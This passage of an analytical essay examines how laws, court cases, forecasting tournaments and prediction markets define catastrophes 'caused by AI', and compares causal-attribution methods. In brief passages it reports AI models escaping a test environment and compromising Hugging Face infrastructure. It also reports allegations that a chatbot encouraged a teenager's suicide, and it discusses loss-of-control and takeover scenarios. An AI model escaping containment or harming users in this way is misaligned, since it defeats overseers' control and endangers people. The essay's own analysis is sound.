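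This broad wording in Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medicine, credit and recruitment. A separate article excludes purely military systems from the Act, so the missile-warning case would not be covered even if the system had indirectly caused the harm. If the contractor had sold a similar system to a civilian air-traffic authority, it would have had a duty to report as the system's provider. In the same case, the California and New York laws would place that duty on the company that trained the model.

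General chatbots are usually not high-risk systems in this sense. A different article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the Commission's draft expressly does not cover that duty. OpenAI notified the AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

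The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that accompanied the draft, gave August 2026 as the start of the Article 73 rules. An amendment has since postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

The table applies each definition to the two invented cases, assuming that the model is large enough for the law in question to cover it and that the nerve agent killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

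| Law | Missile-warning case | Nerve-agent attack |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably not covered: the model made an honest mistake, and people acted on it | Covered: the model gave expert help that was not public |
| EU AI Act | Not covered: the Act excludes purely military systems, though the causal wording would fit | Probably covered, under the separate duty for general-purpose models |
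| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered: the false report caused the use of a nuclear weapon | Covered: the model materially enabled the making of a chemical weapon |

### A duty to report and a duty to pay

A company that breaks New York's law can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to report an incident, making a false statement about risk and ignoring its own published safety plan. A company that met these duties would owe nothing under the Act even if its model caused thousands of deaths. Victims cannot sue under the Act, but they can still sue under ordinary tort law, which uses the older causal tests. The Act also preserves the developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

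California's law has small penalties too. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. SB 1047, a more ambitious bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Its causal phrase would therefore have helped determine whether a company had breached that duty.

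It makes sense for reporting duties to reach further back than liability. Suppose that 100 accidents each have a 5 percent chance of being due to a fault in one model, and that each report costs the company and the regulator a combined $10,000. Reporting all 100 would cost $1 million and should reveal about five accidents that the model's faults caused, which is a low cost if every hospital in Europe uses the model. A court that made the company pay for all 100 accidents would be wrong about 95 times. The Commission gives early warning as the first aim of Article 73, and a warning is of little use if companies wait until they are sure of the cause.

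The wording cannot cover causes indefinitely far back, because regulators have to read the reports they receive. The Commission warns that without a filter, the duty in its own rules could produce a flow of reports that need no action. But reports could be filtered by whether the regulator would learn something from the incident, rather than by fault. On that test, the missile-warning case should rank near the top.

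Another Californian law, Assembly Bill 316, does concern liability. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that other people were at fault. In the version of the missile-warning case where the system lies, the company could not tell a Californian court that the system's own decision broke the chain of causation, but it could still blame the ministry for removing the screen.

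### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

American courts have begun to consider liability in suits over suicides. The two best-known cases each concern one teenager's death, well below the threshold in SB 53, so the judges have applied ordinary tort law.

Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbot characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The company's main argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument so early in the case and let most of the claims proceed, including negligence and wrongful death.

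She also let the case continue against Google, which said that it had not designed or run the app. Garcia had alleged that Google supplied the underlying technology and helped build it into the product, which can be enough to make a component supplier liable. The company in the missile-warning case is related to the contractor in much the same way, though it might have had no part in the contractor's work. A judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether anyone had caused the death. No jury decided that either, because Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

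Causation is a central dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine died in California in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT caused the death. It argues that Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke the terms of use, which forbade minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbade all users to bypass its safety measures.

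The first argument is about whether ChatGPT made a difference, and the last treats Raine's own conduct as the cause that matters. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The parents' amended complaint goes further, alleging that OpenAI weakened the model's instructions before he died so that it would keep talking about suicide where it had once refused. If true, this answers the misuse argument strongly, because the company would have removed a precaution against the same conduct it now calls a breach of the rules. It answers the argument about his earlier history less well, because that argument depends on what he would have done without ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on either point.

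Older law favours the defendants to some extent. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that relieves earlier wrongdoers of responsibility. But in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The exception for people who had a duty to guard against the later act could also apply. OpenAI trained its model to respond to users in distress, which suggests it expected some of them to be suicidal, and a court could treat that as a reason to impose such a duty.

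The evidence in these cases is unusually good because the chat logs record most of the exchange between the model and the person who died. In the missile-warning case, survivors would have the false report and perhaps the system's internal records. But they would also need to know what the officer and the leader were thinking, which a government might keep secret for decades.

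## Writing "caused by AI" into a forecasting question

Forecasters need a causal phrase as much as legislators do, because they can't estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe without deciding which catastrophes count. People usually skip this step in conversation. AI researchers often quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the chance that AI brings about an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation. "Brings about" is just as vague, though it attracts less attention. People who run forecasting tournaments and prediction markets have to be more careful, because they need rules for deciding who was right.

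### The tournament's definition

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts estimated the chances of various disasters, debated them in teams and revised their estimates. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or to reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

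*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reused the definition in a set of interviews and gave it in a footnote. For an extinction to count, AI had to be its "direct or proximate cause", which could include events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the year before. The definition combines a legal test of responsibility, a test of what would have happened without AI, and a time limit.

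These tests can disagree. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to design a virus and releases it three months later, killing nearly everyone. The attack depended on AI and fell within the year. But the virus was the direct cause of the deaths, and under Hart and Honoré's basic rule, the terrorist's free and informed act would stop AI from being a proximate cause. A forecaster who read "proximate" that way would exclude deliberate misuse, while one who relied on the footnote's explanation would count it. The organisers probably intended the second reading, since the footnote says the definition "encompasses" such events. If so, "direct or proximate" adds little and could mislead forecasters.

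The but-for part allows for chance, and it applies to AI in general, not to one system. If two faulty AI warning systems both report an attack, neither report is a but-for cause of the launch, but AI is. But the words "extremely unlikely" may exclude some catastrophes that AI made more likely. Suppose AI raises the chance of a man-made plague this century from 5 to 10 percent, a plague happens, and nobody can tell whether the culprits needed AI. A plague would not have been extremely unlikely without AI, so this one may not count, and the definition could miss all of the risk that AI added.

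The one-year limit is arbitrary, as any time limit would be, and it excludes catastrophes that develop slowly. An AI arms race might worsen relations between two countries for fifteen years and end in a war that would have happened even if both sides had switched off their AI systems a year earlier. An AI system might help discover a way of making pathogens that somebody uses eight years later. Neither catastrophe would count, although both depended on AI. Read literally, the limit can even exclude a direct attack. If an AI system released a virus that took three years to bring the population below 5,000, the release would fall outside the limit. The organisers presumably meant a year before the deaths began, but they didn't state this in the footnote.

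The limit will also exclude fewer catastrophes as people use AI for more of their work. In 2022, few governments or laboratories relied on AI for important decisions, so the requirement that AI be substantially involved within a year of the catastrophe was hard to meet. Once they all rely on it, AI will have been involved in the final year of nearly every human-made catastrophe, and only the but-for test could still exclude them. Since that test counts coincidences like the speeding streetcar as causes, nearly every catastrophe would meet the definition except natural disasters such as asteroid impacts.

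A forecaster could therefore keep raising an estimate without coming to think AI is more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) announced a dashboard that tracks language models' forecasts of catastrophes in close to real time. Depending on the causal wording of the question, a rising forecast on such a dashboard could mean that AI had become more dangerous or only that it had become more common.

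### The tournament's results and its follow-up survey

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3 percent, as Rose Hadshar reported in a summary written with the institute. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.13 and 12 percent. These forecasts are now dated, because the forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

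Both groups worked from the same definition, so the gap between them came from different beliefs about the world or different readings of the same words. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument hardly moved either group. The scoring may have made the definition's exact wording seem unimportant. Because nobody could wait until 2100 to see who was right, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. To score well, a forecaster had to guess how other people understood "caused by AI", regardless of the definition.

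After the tournament, the institute surveyed participants, asking them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100. It defined AGI roughly as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy just as much. The median forecast was 1 percent among 78 superforecasters and 6 percent among 23 experts. In the tournament, the same participants' median forecasts for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225 percent and 2 percent. Hadshar writes in a summary that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts of extinction from AI.

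But the survey question had no causal clause. It covered extinction from engineered diseases, nuclear war and asteroids as well as from AI, and it dropped the threshold of 5,000 survivors. A superforecaster might put extinction from AI at 0.3 percent and from everything else at 0.7 percent, and think that AGI would change neither number. This person would answer 0.3 percent in the tournament and 1 percent in the survey, more than tripling the figure without believing that AGI adds any danger. The real superforecasters thought AI about ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, so nuclear war explains little of their increase. Engineered diseases might explain more.

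Dropping "caused by AI" from the question removes the need to judge causation. The answer then includes catastrophes that come about through arms races, old discoveries and every other slow route. But it doesn't show how much of the total risk is due to AI unless the forecaster also estimates the risk in a world without AGI, and that comparison has its own problems.

### What Metaculus and Manifold count

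Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a probability and see the combined forecast. Its copy of the tournament question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), has the same but-for test and one-year limit in its small print.

Metaculus' older *Ragnarök Question Series* is worded differently. Forecasters assume that a global catastrophe has killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, then estimate the chance that it was due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode", meaning that it resulted "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". "Principally" requires them to rank causes, and theories of degrees of causation have not supplied an agreed way to do that. "Deployment" may leave out a system that escapes during training. It is also unclear whether a terrorist's successful use of a working model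 counts as a failure.

Two other Metaculus questions cover events "precipitated by AI malfunction". They require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, and they exclude events where a person ordered the harm or where human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system, caused it. The negligence exclusion could rule out almost any accident, because somebody could have monitored the system better. In the missile-warning case, it might exclude the city's destruction because the ministry removed the screen.

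Manifold is a prediction market that mostly uses play money. Any user can write a question, so the causal rules vary widely:

- Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths excludes war and other human decisions in which AI is only a tool. It also excludes behaviour that the operators could reasonably have predicted, and risks that they knew about and ignored.
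- Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a question written by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, defines the primary cause by legal or moral fault. If an AI system designs a bridge that nobody reviews, its collapse counts. If an engineer who knows that the system makes mistakes signs off on the design, the collapse is the engineer's fault.
- Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires an official body or major news organisation to report that AI was a primary cause. Operational advice such as "safe to proceed" can count if people follow it, but diffuse effects on mental health or radicalisation generally can't.
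- Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* or 100 deaths requires the incident to be a direct consequence of what the AI did, and also something that would not have happened without it. Ordinary software bugs and simple narrow models do not qualify.

Some of these rules have strange results. Employees of AI companies have warned publicly that AI could exterminate people. If one of those companies built a system that killed millions, the first question might exclude the deaths because the operators had known of the risk. Under Carlini's rule, a government could reduce the number of deaths counted as caused by AI by having officials sign every AI recommendation, even if they never read one. The creator of the "blamed" question ruled in December 2025 that deaths from self-driving cars would count towards the 1,000, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. A fleet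 that killed 1,000 people where human drivers would have killed 5,000 could then resolve the question as "yes".

The table gives the most recent forecast found for each question. The question in the second row is conditional on the deaths occurring, so its figure is the chance that AI would be to blame for them.

| Question | Harm | Period | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| will_aldred (2024), Metaculus page listing the tournament question | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Before 2100 | 1% | November 2025 |
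| Metaculus, AI failure-mode | A tenth of humanity | Before 2100 | 25% | June 2026 |
| Metaculus, malfunction | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% | October 2025 |
| Metaculus, larger malfunction | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% | October 2025 |
| Manifold, direct consequence | 100 deaths or $1 billion | By end of 2030 | 71% | October 2025 |
| Manifold, blamed | 1,000 deaths | By end of 2035 | 73% | February 2026 |
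| Manifold, rogue AI | 1 million deaths | Before 2100 | 78% | February 2026 |

### Why the gaps do not measure the causal clause

The causal wording is a poor explanation for the differences in the table. The rogue-AI question has one of the strictest causal rules but nearly the highest probability. It requires far fewer deaths than the extinction question, and only eight people had traded on it.

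The two questions about 100 deaths or $1 billion are the most similar pair. The Metaculus version has the higher probability, 80 percent against 71, even though it excludes cases where the AI obeyed orders or humans were negligent, which should lower its probability, all else being equal. But it also runs for a year longer and has different forecasters, and either difference could easily outweigh the effect of the causal clause.

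The failure-mode question needs a conversion before it can be compared with the others. Metaculus forecasters at one time gave a 33 percent chance of a global catastrophe this century. Multiplying that by the 25 percent implies about an 8 percent chance of a catastrophe due to AI. This is eight times the figure for the tournament question, but killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than killing all but 5,000 people. In the tournament, the same superforecasters gave the smaller disaster more than five times the probability of the larger one.

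Different people give very different probabilities even when the wording of the question is identical. McCaslin and colleagues used the tournament's definition of extinction, and 13 of their 21 experts gave a probability above 10 percent, while the tournament experts' median was 3 percent. The interviewers had found their experts through recommendations from their funders and their own contacts, and many worked on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger gap. The organisers of an event at Harvard asked the audience a question adapted from a survey of AI researchers. The audience's median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60 percent, while the researchers' median had been 5 percent. However, the organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered bands instead of free numbers, more than two years had passed, and people who attend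 a talk on extinction may be unusually worried about it. The two medians don't show how much each of these differences mattered.

### Newer expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular group of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely a catastrophe is that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, first from any cause and then "directly caused by AI". *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 percent chance of one from any cause. If progress is slow, the median expert gives a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe.

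Asking for both numbers is a clear improvement because it shows how much of the total danger each person attributes to AI. The median share was 67 percent with rapid progress and about 30 percent with slow progress. The causal wording is less satisfactory, because the institute's summary calls the same event "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others. The missile-warning case is plainly AI-related, but a strict reader would deny that AI directly caused the deaths, since a leader ordered the launch and a warhead killed the victims.

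The panel's written reasons suggest that people read the question differently. Some who attributed a large share to AI argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. The first argument fits a rule that counts any involvement of AI much better than it fits the word "directly". Part of the disagreement about AI's share may therefore be about what "caused" means.

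In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The other panel's experts gave an AI catastrophe only a 0.3 percent chance by 2030. But the larger panel set a much lower threshold for catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the other panel's was a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people.

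The larger panel's causal rule was also broad. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts both the use of AI to develop weapons and competition between developers as kinds of risk. Because misuse and arms races were included from the start, no expert had to decide whether AI was the proximate cause. These risks overlap, since an arms race can lead to the use of weapons, so adding up their probabilities would count some catastrophes twice.

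The Harvard organisers had borrowed their question from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. The question had no deadline and no rule for what counted as "causing". An "advance" might include a discovery that people later misuse without any AI. The middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

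In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave the same question to 241 language models and had each name the most likely primary cause. On average, 88 percent of a model's answers named loss of control over AI and 10 percent named competitive pressure, while almost none named malicious use. This follow-up helps show what the models' estimates refer to, but it does not measure how they would divide the risk among the causes. A model that attributed 40 percent of the risk to loss of control and 20 percent to each of the other three causes would give the same answer as one that attributed all of it to loss of control.

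### One set of beliefs under four rules

To see how much the causal clause can matter when nothing else changes, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe this century that kills a tenth of humanity at 10 percent, and divides it among six routes that cannot overlap. In the arms-race route, the war would still have happened without any AI in its final year, but not without the earlier race. In the discovery route, people needed AI to find the technology but not to use it. The table shows how many percentage points each route contributes under each rule.

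| Route and probability | Only AI acting alone | Misuse also counts | Depended on AI within a year | Depended on AI at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone, 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberate misuse, 1.5% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| War from a recent AI error, 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| War from a long AI arms race, 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Technology AI helped discover years before, 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
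| Unrelated causes, 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of AI-caused catastrophe** | **1%** | **2.5%** | **3%** | **6%** |

The forecaster can truthfully report any of the four totals. AI's share of all catastrophic risk could likewise be anything from 10 to 60 percent, so people can disagree about that share without disagreeing about what will happen. Other rules count different combinations of routes. A rule that counted malfunctions but not misuse would give 1.5 percent, as long as it didn't exclude the war from a recent error because someone had been negligent.

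The example also shows how what counts as caused by AI under the tournament's definition can change over time. Suppose that by 2045 armies cannot fight and laboratories cannot make anything without AI. The arms-race war and the misuse of the old discovery would then depend on AI in their final year too. The third column would rise from 3 to 6 percent, even though each route would be as likely as before.

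None of the four totals is much help to a person with a particular job. Someone who works on controlling AI systems needs the 1 percent, and a diplomat trying to slow an arms race needs the 2 percent, which is not the total under any rule. A forecaster who published the six rows would serve both, and readers could apply whichever rule they preferred.

### A checklist for drafting

Anyone who writes a question about catastrophes caused by AI should settle the following points before asking for a probability:

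1. **The harm.** Give a number of deaths, a period in which they must happen and a final date. Vague outcomes are hard to repair later. Jhrosenberg, a forum account used by one of the tournament's authors, describes struggling to find criteria for the "destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A later project used measurable conditions, such as a population below one million for at least a million years.
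2. **What counts as AI.** Decide whether a spelling checker or an old radar program is enough.
3. **What to imagine away.** A forecaster might remove one system, all AI from the past year, or all AI that ever existed. These can give three different answers.
4. **How much difference AI must make.** "At least twice as likely" is easier to apply than "substantial" or "principally".
5. **Human decisions.** Give separate answers for deliberate misuse, obeyed orders, careless supervision and honest reliance on a false report. A single phrase such as "human error" will not cover all four.
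6. **The clock.** If there is a time limit, state which act by the AI starts it and whether it stops at the first death or the last.
7. **The judge.** Say whose finding settles the question, and whether that person must establish that AI caused the harm or only that somebody blamed it.
8. **Test cases.** Print a few difficult cases with their answers. The missile-warning case, a terrorist with a chatbot and an arms race that ends in war would expose most ambiguities.

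Once these points are settled, the drafter can leave out terms such as "direct" and "proximate". If the drafter and colleagues can't agree on the points, it is better to ask for the probability of the catastrophe from any cause and have respondents divide that probability among listed routes. The list needs a rule for overlaps, such as "if two routes fit, choose the one nearer the top".

### An experiment on the wording

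Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change the answers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median dates moved by more than 69 years when a survey described a similar level of AI progress in terms of automating labour. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI was 10 percent, twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a vivid cause may raise people's estimates even when it narrows the question.

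An experiment on the causal clause would therefore need to keep everything else the same. Organisers could draw forecasters from one group, fix the harm and the deadline, and randomly assign each person one of the four rules in the example. Everyone would classify the same test cases as caused by AI or not, then divide the total risk among the six routes.

The last two steps would help to explain any result. Each person's estimates for the routes imply an answer under the assigned rule, which the organisers could compare with the answer that person gave. If someone assigned the strictest rule answers 6 percent, but their routes add up to 1 percent under it, they have ignored or misunderstood the rule. The test cases would help to show which. Some participants should estimate the routes first, in case the list changes their estimates.

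Such an experiment would need many people because the researchers' answers varied widely. Kauk reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that spread, by the usual formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between averages of 3 and 6 percent at the 5 percent significance level would require about 920 people for each wording. Distinguishing 2.5 from 3 percent would require more than 33,000 for each. Comparing each person's answer with their own routes would require far fewer, because it removes most of the disagreement about how dangerous the world is.

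A pilot with language models could quickly find test cases that the question's wording doesn't settle. Kauk collected more than 3,000 answers from models in one day, and their estimates varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. But 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models may partly have repeated published numbers. Measuring how much the causal clause changes human forecasts would still require asking people.

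## Dividing an event or a risk among overlapping causes

When a forecaster divides the risk of catastrophe among listed routes, a nuclear war that starts with a false AI report fits under both AI and nuclear weapons. A rule such as "choose the one nearer the top" assigns all of that war's risk to whichever route the drafter listed first. An assessor can avoid this by keeping every real cause on the list and giving each one a weight. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to weight the causes of a single event, such as the destruction of the city, and other methods weight the causes of a catastrophe that may never happen. In many of these methods the weights do not add up to 100 percent, which often leads to mistakes.

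### Scoring the causes of a single event

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation to score each cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome. The score is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If Mr B beats Mr G by 6 votes to 5, the result already depends on each of Mr B's votes, so *k* is 0 and each of his voters scores 1. If he wins 11–0, no single vote makes a difference, but if five of his voters had switched, he would have won 6–5 and the result would have depended on each vote he had left. In that case *k* is 5, and each voter scores 1/6.

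The score separates cases that a yes-or-no test treats alike. The NESS test counts each of the 220 members of parliament who voted down the testing bill as a cause of its failure, as it would if the bill had failed by one vote. With 220 votes against and 180 in favour, 20 other opponents would have had to switch sides before one more switch could pass the bill, so each opponent scores 1/21. Two faulty warning systems that report an attack at the same moment score 1/2 each, because without one report the launch would have depended on the other. If the leader had required both reports before launching, each would score 1.

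These scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. They total 11/6 in the 11–0 vote, and 2 when the leader needs both reports. They also do not shrink as a cause gets further from the event. The invention of the transistor passes the but-for test, so it scores 1, twice as much as either of the two faulty systems whose reports were each enough to start the war. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. That name would at least discourage people from reading a score of 1 as sole responsibility.

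When one false report arrives a minute before the other, the late report scores 0. The early report scores 1 if the investigator is allowed to imagine that the late report still came and the leader ignored it. If that is too far-fetched, the investigator must instead imagine that the second system sent no report. That counts as one change, so the early report scores 1/2.

The formula also leaves out the size of each contribution. In one of the paper's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear only 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person 1/2 and suggest weighting the score by the size of the load. By their own definition, though, both should score 1, because removing either load alone would have saved the porch, and the weights make no difference when no other change is needed. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds,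 either load would have been enough to collapse it. The weights do help in that case, giving scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

Halpern later called the formula "admittedly a naive definition" in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* and listed some alternatives. One halves the score for every change needed, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32. Another scores a cause by the fraction of possible changes that would make it critical. Suppose one of Mr B's supporters controls eight votes, which can be split, and another controls three. The supporter with three votes becomes critical if the other gives Mr B three, four or five votes instead of eight. That is three of the eight possible changes, so the score is 3/8, compared with 1/2 under the original formula. The original would still give 1/2 if the larger supporter controlled 1,000 votes and the smaller one only one. An expert witness who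 used one of these formulas would have to explain to the judge why it suited the case.

### Partial causes and full responsibility

The choice of formula matters because one cause can be closer to necessary and another closer to sufficient, as with the oxygen and the lightning in a forest fire. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, sees no principled way to say which of two such causes contributed more, and concludes that causation has no degrees.

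The two warning systems raise the same difficulty. Each report was sufficient but unnecessary if the leader needed only one, and necessary but insufficient if the leader needed both. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each system a higher score in the second case, while a measure of how close each report came to being sufficient would give it a higher score in the first.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees can be useful even if there is no single correct way to measure them. Their main reason is that scientists have too many causes to deal with. A well-known map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them, and a list that long does little to explain why obesity rose in one town. They also point out that ordinary people think in degrees. When three members of a cooking team score highly and one high score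 would have been enough to win, observers rate each of the three as less of a cause of the win than a lone high scorer. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts such ratings closely. People sometimes report complete confidence that something was a weak cause, so the lower ratings do not just express doubt.

That is a good case for weighting causes when explaining or preventing an event. But Illari and colleagues agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility, so a contractor's causal score of 1/2 is not a reason to halve the contractor's blame.

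Some philosophers deny that other people's involvement reduces anyone's responsibility. Michael Zimmerman wrote that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie", so several people can each be fully responsible for one death. Kiener applies this to AI in *AI and Responsibility*, and thinks too many people will be responsible for what an AI system does, though the common worry is that nobody will be. In one of his examples, an engineer, Carol, has written software that sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road and speeds the car up. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted tyres with less grip. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

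In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan must each answer to the victims, even if neither was careless, because each contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Answering means explaining what they did and why, and perhaps apologising. It does not by itself mean paying or going to prison. The duty to answer does not come in degrees, though the victims may have reason to approach the larger contributor first.

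This would work well after the destruction of the city. The company, the contractor, the ministry, the officer and the leader could all owe the survivors an explanation, and none could refuse on the grounds that the others were also responsible. The inventor of the transistor had no duty to guard against false alarms, so would not owe them one.

It does not settle how a court should divide damages. *Partial Liability* (Kaiserman, 2017) argues that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that the defendant's wrongdoing contributed to it. American courts have often followed joint and several liability instead, under which the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers. Suppose the company and the contractor each contributed half of a $10 billion loss, and the contractor is bankrupt. On Kaiserman's principle, the survivors get $5 billion and bear the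 rest themselves. Under joint and several liability, the company pays $10 billion and can try to recover half from the contractor. Joint and several liability seems better here because the other wrongdoer, not the victims, bears the risk that a wrongdoer is bankrupt. The weights can still be used to settle what the defendants owe each other.

### Risks, risk factors and shares above 100 percent

Forecasters face a similar problem with events that have not happened. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord separates existential risks, such as an engineered pandemic, from risk factors, which make such disasters more likely. He compares this to counting deaths either by disease, such as heart disease, or by the habits that contributed to them, such as smoking. War between great powers is one of his main examples of a risk factor, since it could lead to the use of weapons that nobody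 would use in peacetime.

AI can be both a risk and a risk factor. A system that turns on its operators and kills everyone would be a risk in its own right, while a system that gives leaders less time to check a warning is a risk factor for nuclear war.

Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for a catastrophe this century:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 3% |
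| With nuclear weapons | 2% | 8% |

The world has both AI and nuclear weapons, so the risk is 8 percent. Removing AI would lower it to 2 percent, a cut of 6 percentage points, or 75 percent of the total. Removing nuclear weapons would lower it to 3 percent, a cut of 5 points, or 62.5 percent. The two shares add up to 137.5 percent.

There is no mistake in the arithmetic. In the simplest case that fits these numbers, the 8 points consist of four kinds of future:

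| The catastrophe needs | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A natural pandemic | 0.5 |
| Nuclear weapons only | A war over a border | 1.5 |
| AI only | A virus that an AI system designs | 2.5 |
| Both | A launch after a false AI report | 3.5 |

Removing AI prevents the futures that need only AI and those that need both AI and nuclear weapons. Removing nuclear weapons also prevents the futures that need both, which account for 3.5 points of the risk, so adding the two reductions counts those points twice. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the similar example of a debater who wins by two judges to one. The debater and each of the two judges who voted for them made the difference, though there was only one victory.

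Funders who ignore the overlap will overestimate how much risk they remove. For example, a foundation that pays to remove both AI and nuclear weapons, and adds up the benefits stated in the two proposals, will expect to cut the risk by 11 points. The total risk is only 8 points, and removing both would cut it by 7.5.

The 75 percent figure can also be used after a catastrophe has happened. Chockler and Halpern define an action's degree of blame as its degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations that someone thinks possible. In their example, a farmer, Joe, sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. If the neighbour then catches a cold, there is a one in three chance that it would not have happened without the spraying,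 so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and his share of the damage is $100.

By the same reasoning, if a catastrophe happened and nobody could tell what kind it was, the chance that it depended on AI would be 6/8, or 75 percent, and the chance that it depended on nuclear weapons would be 62.5 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because the same war can depend on both.

### Shapley values

Sometimes people need shares that add up to the total. The usual method is one the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each cause the average amount by which that cause raised the total.

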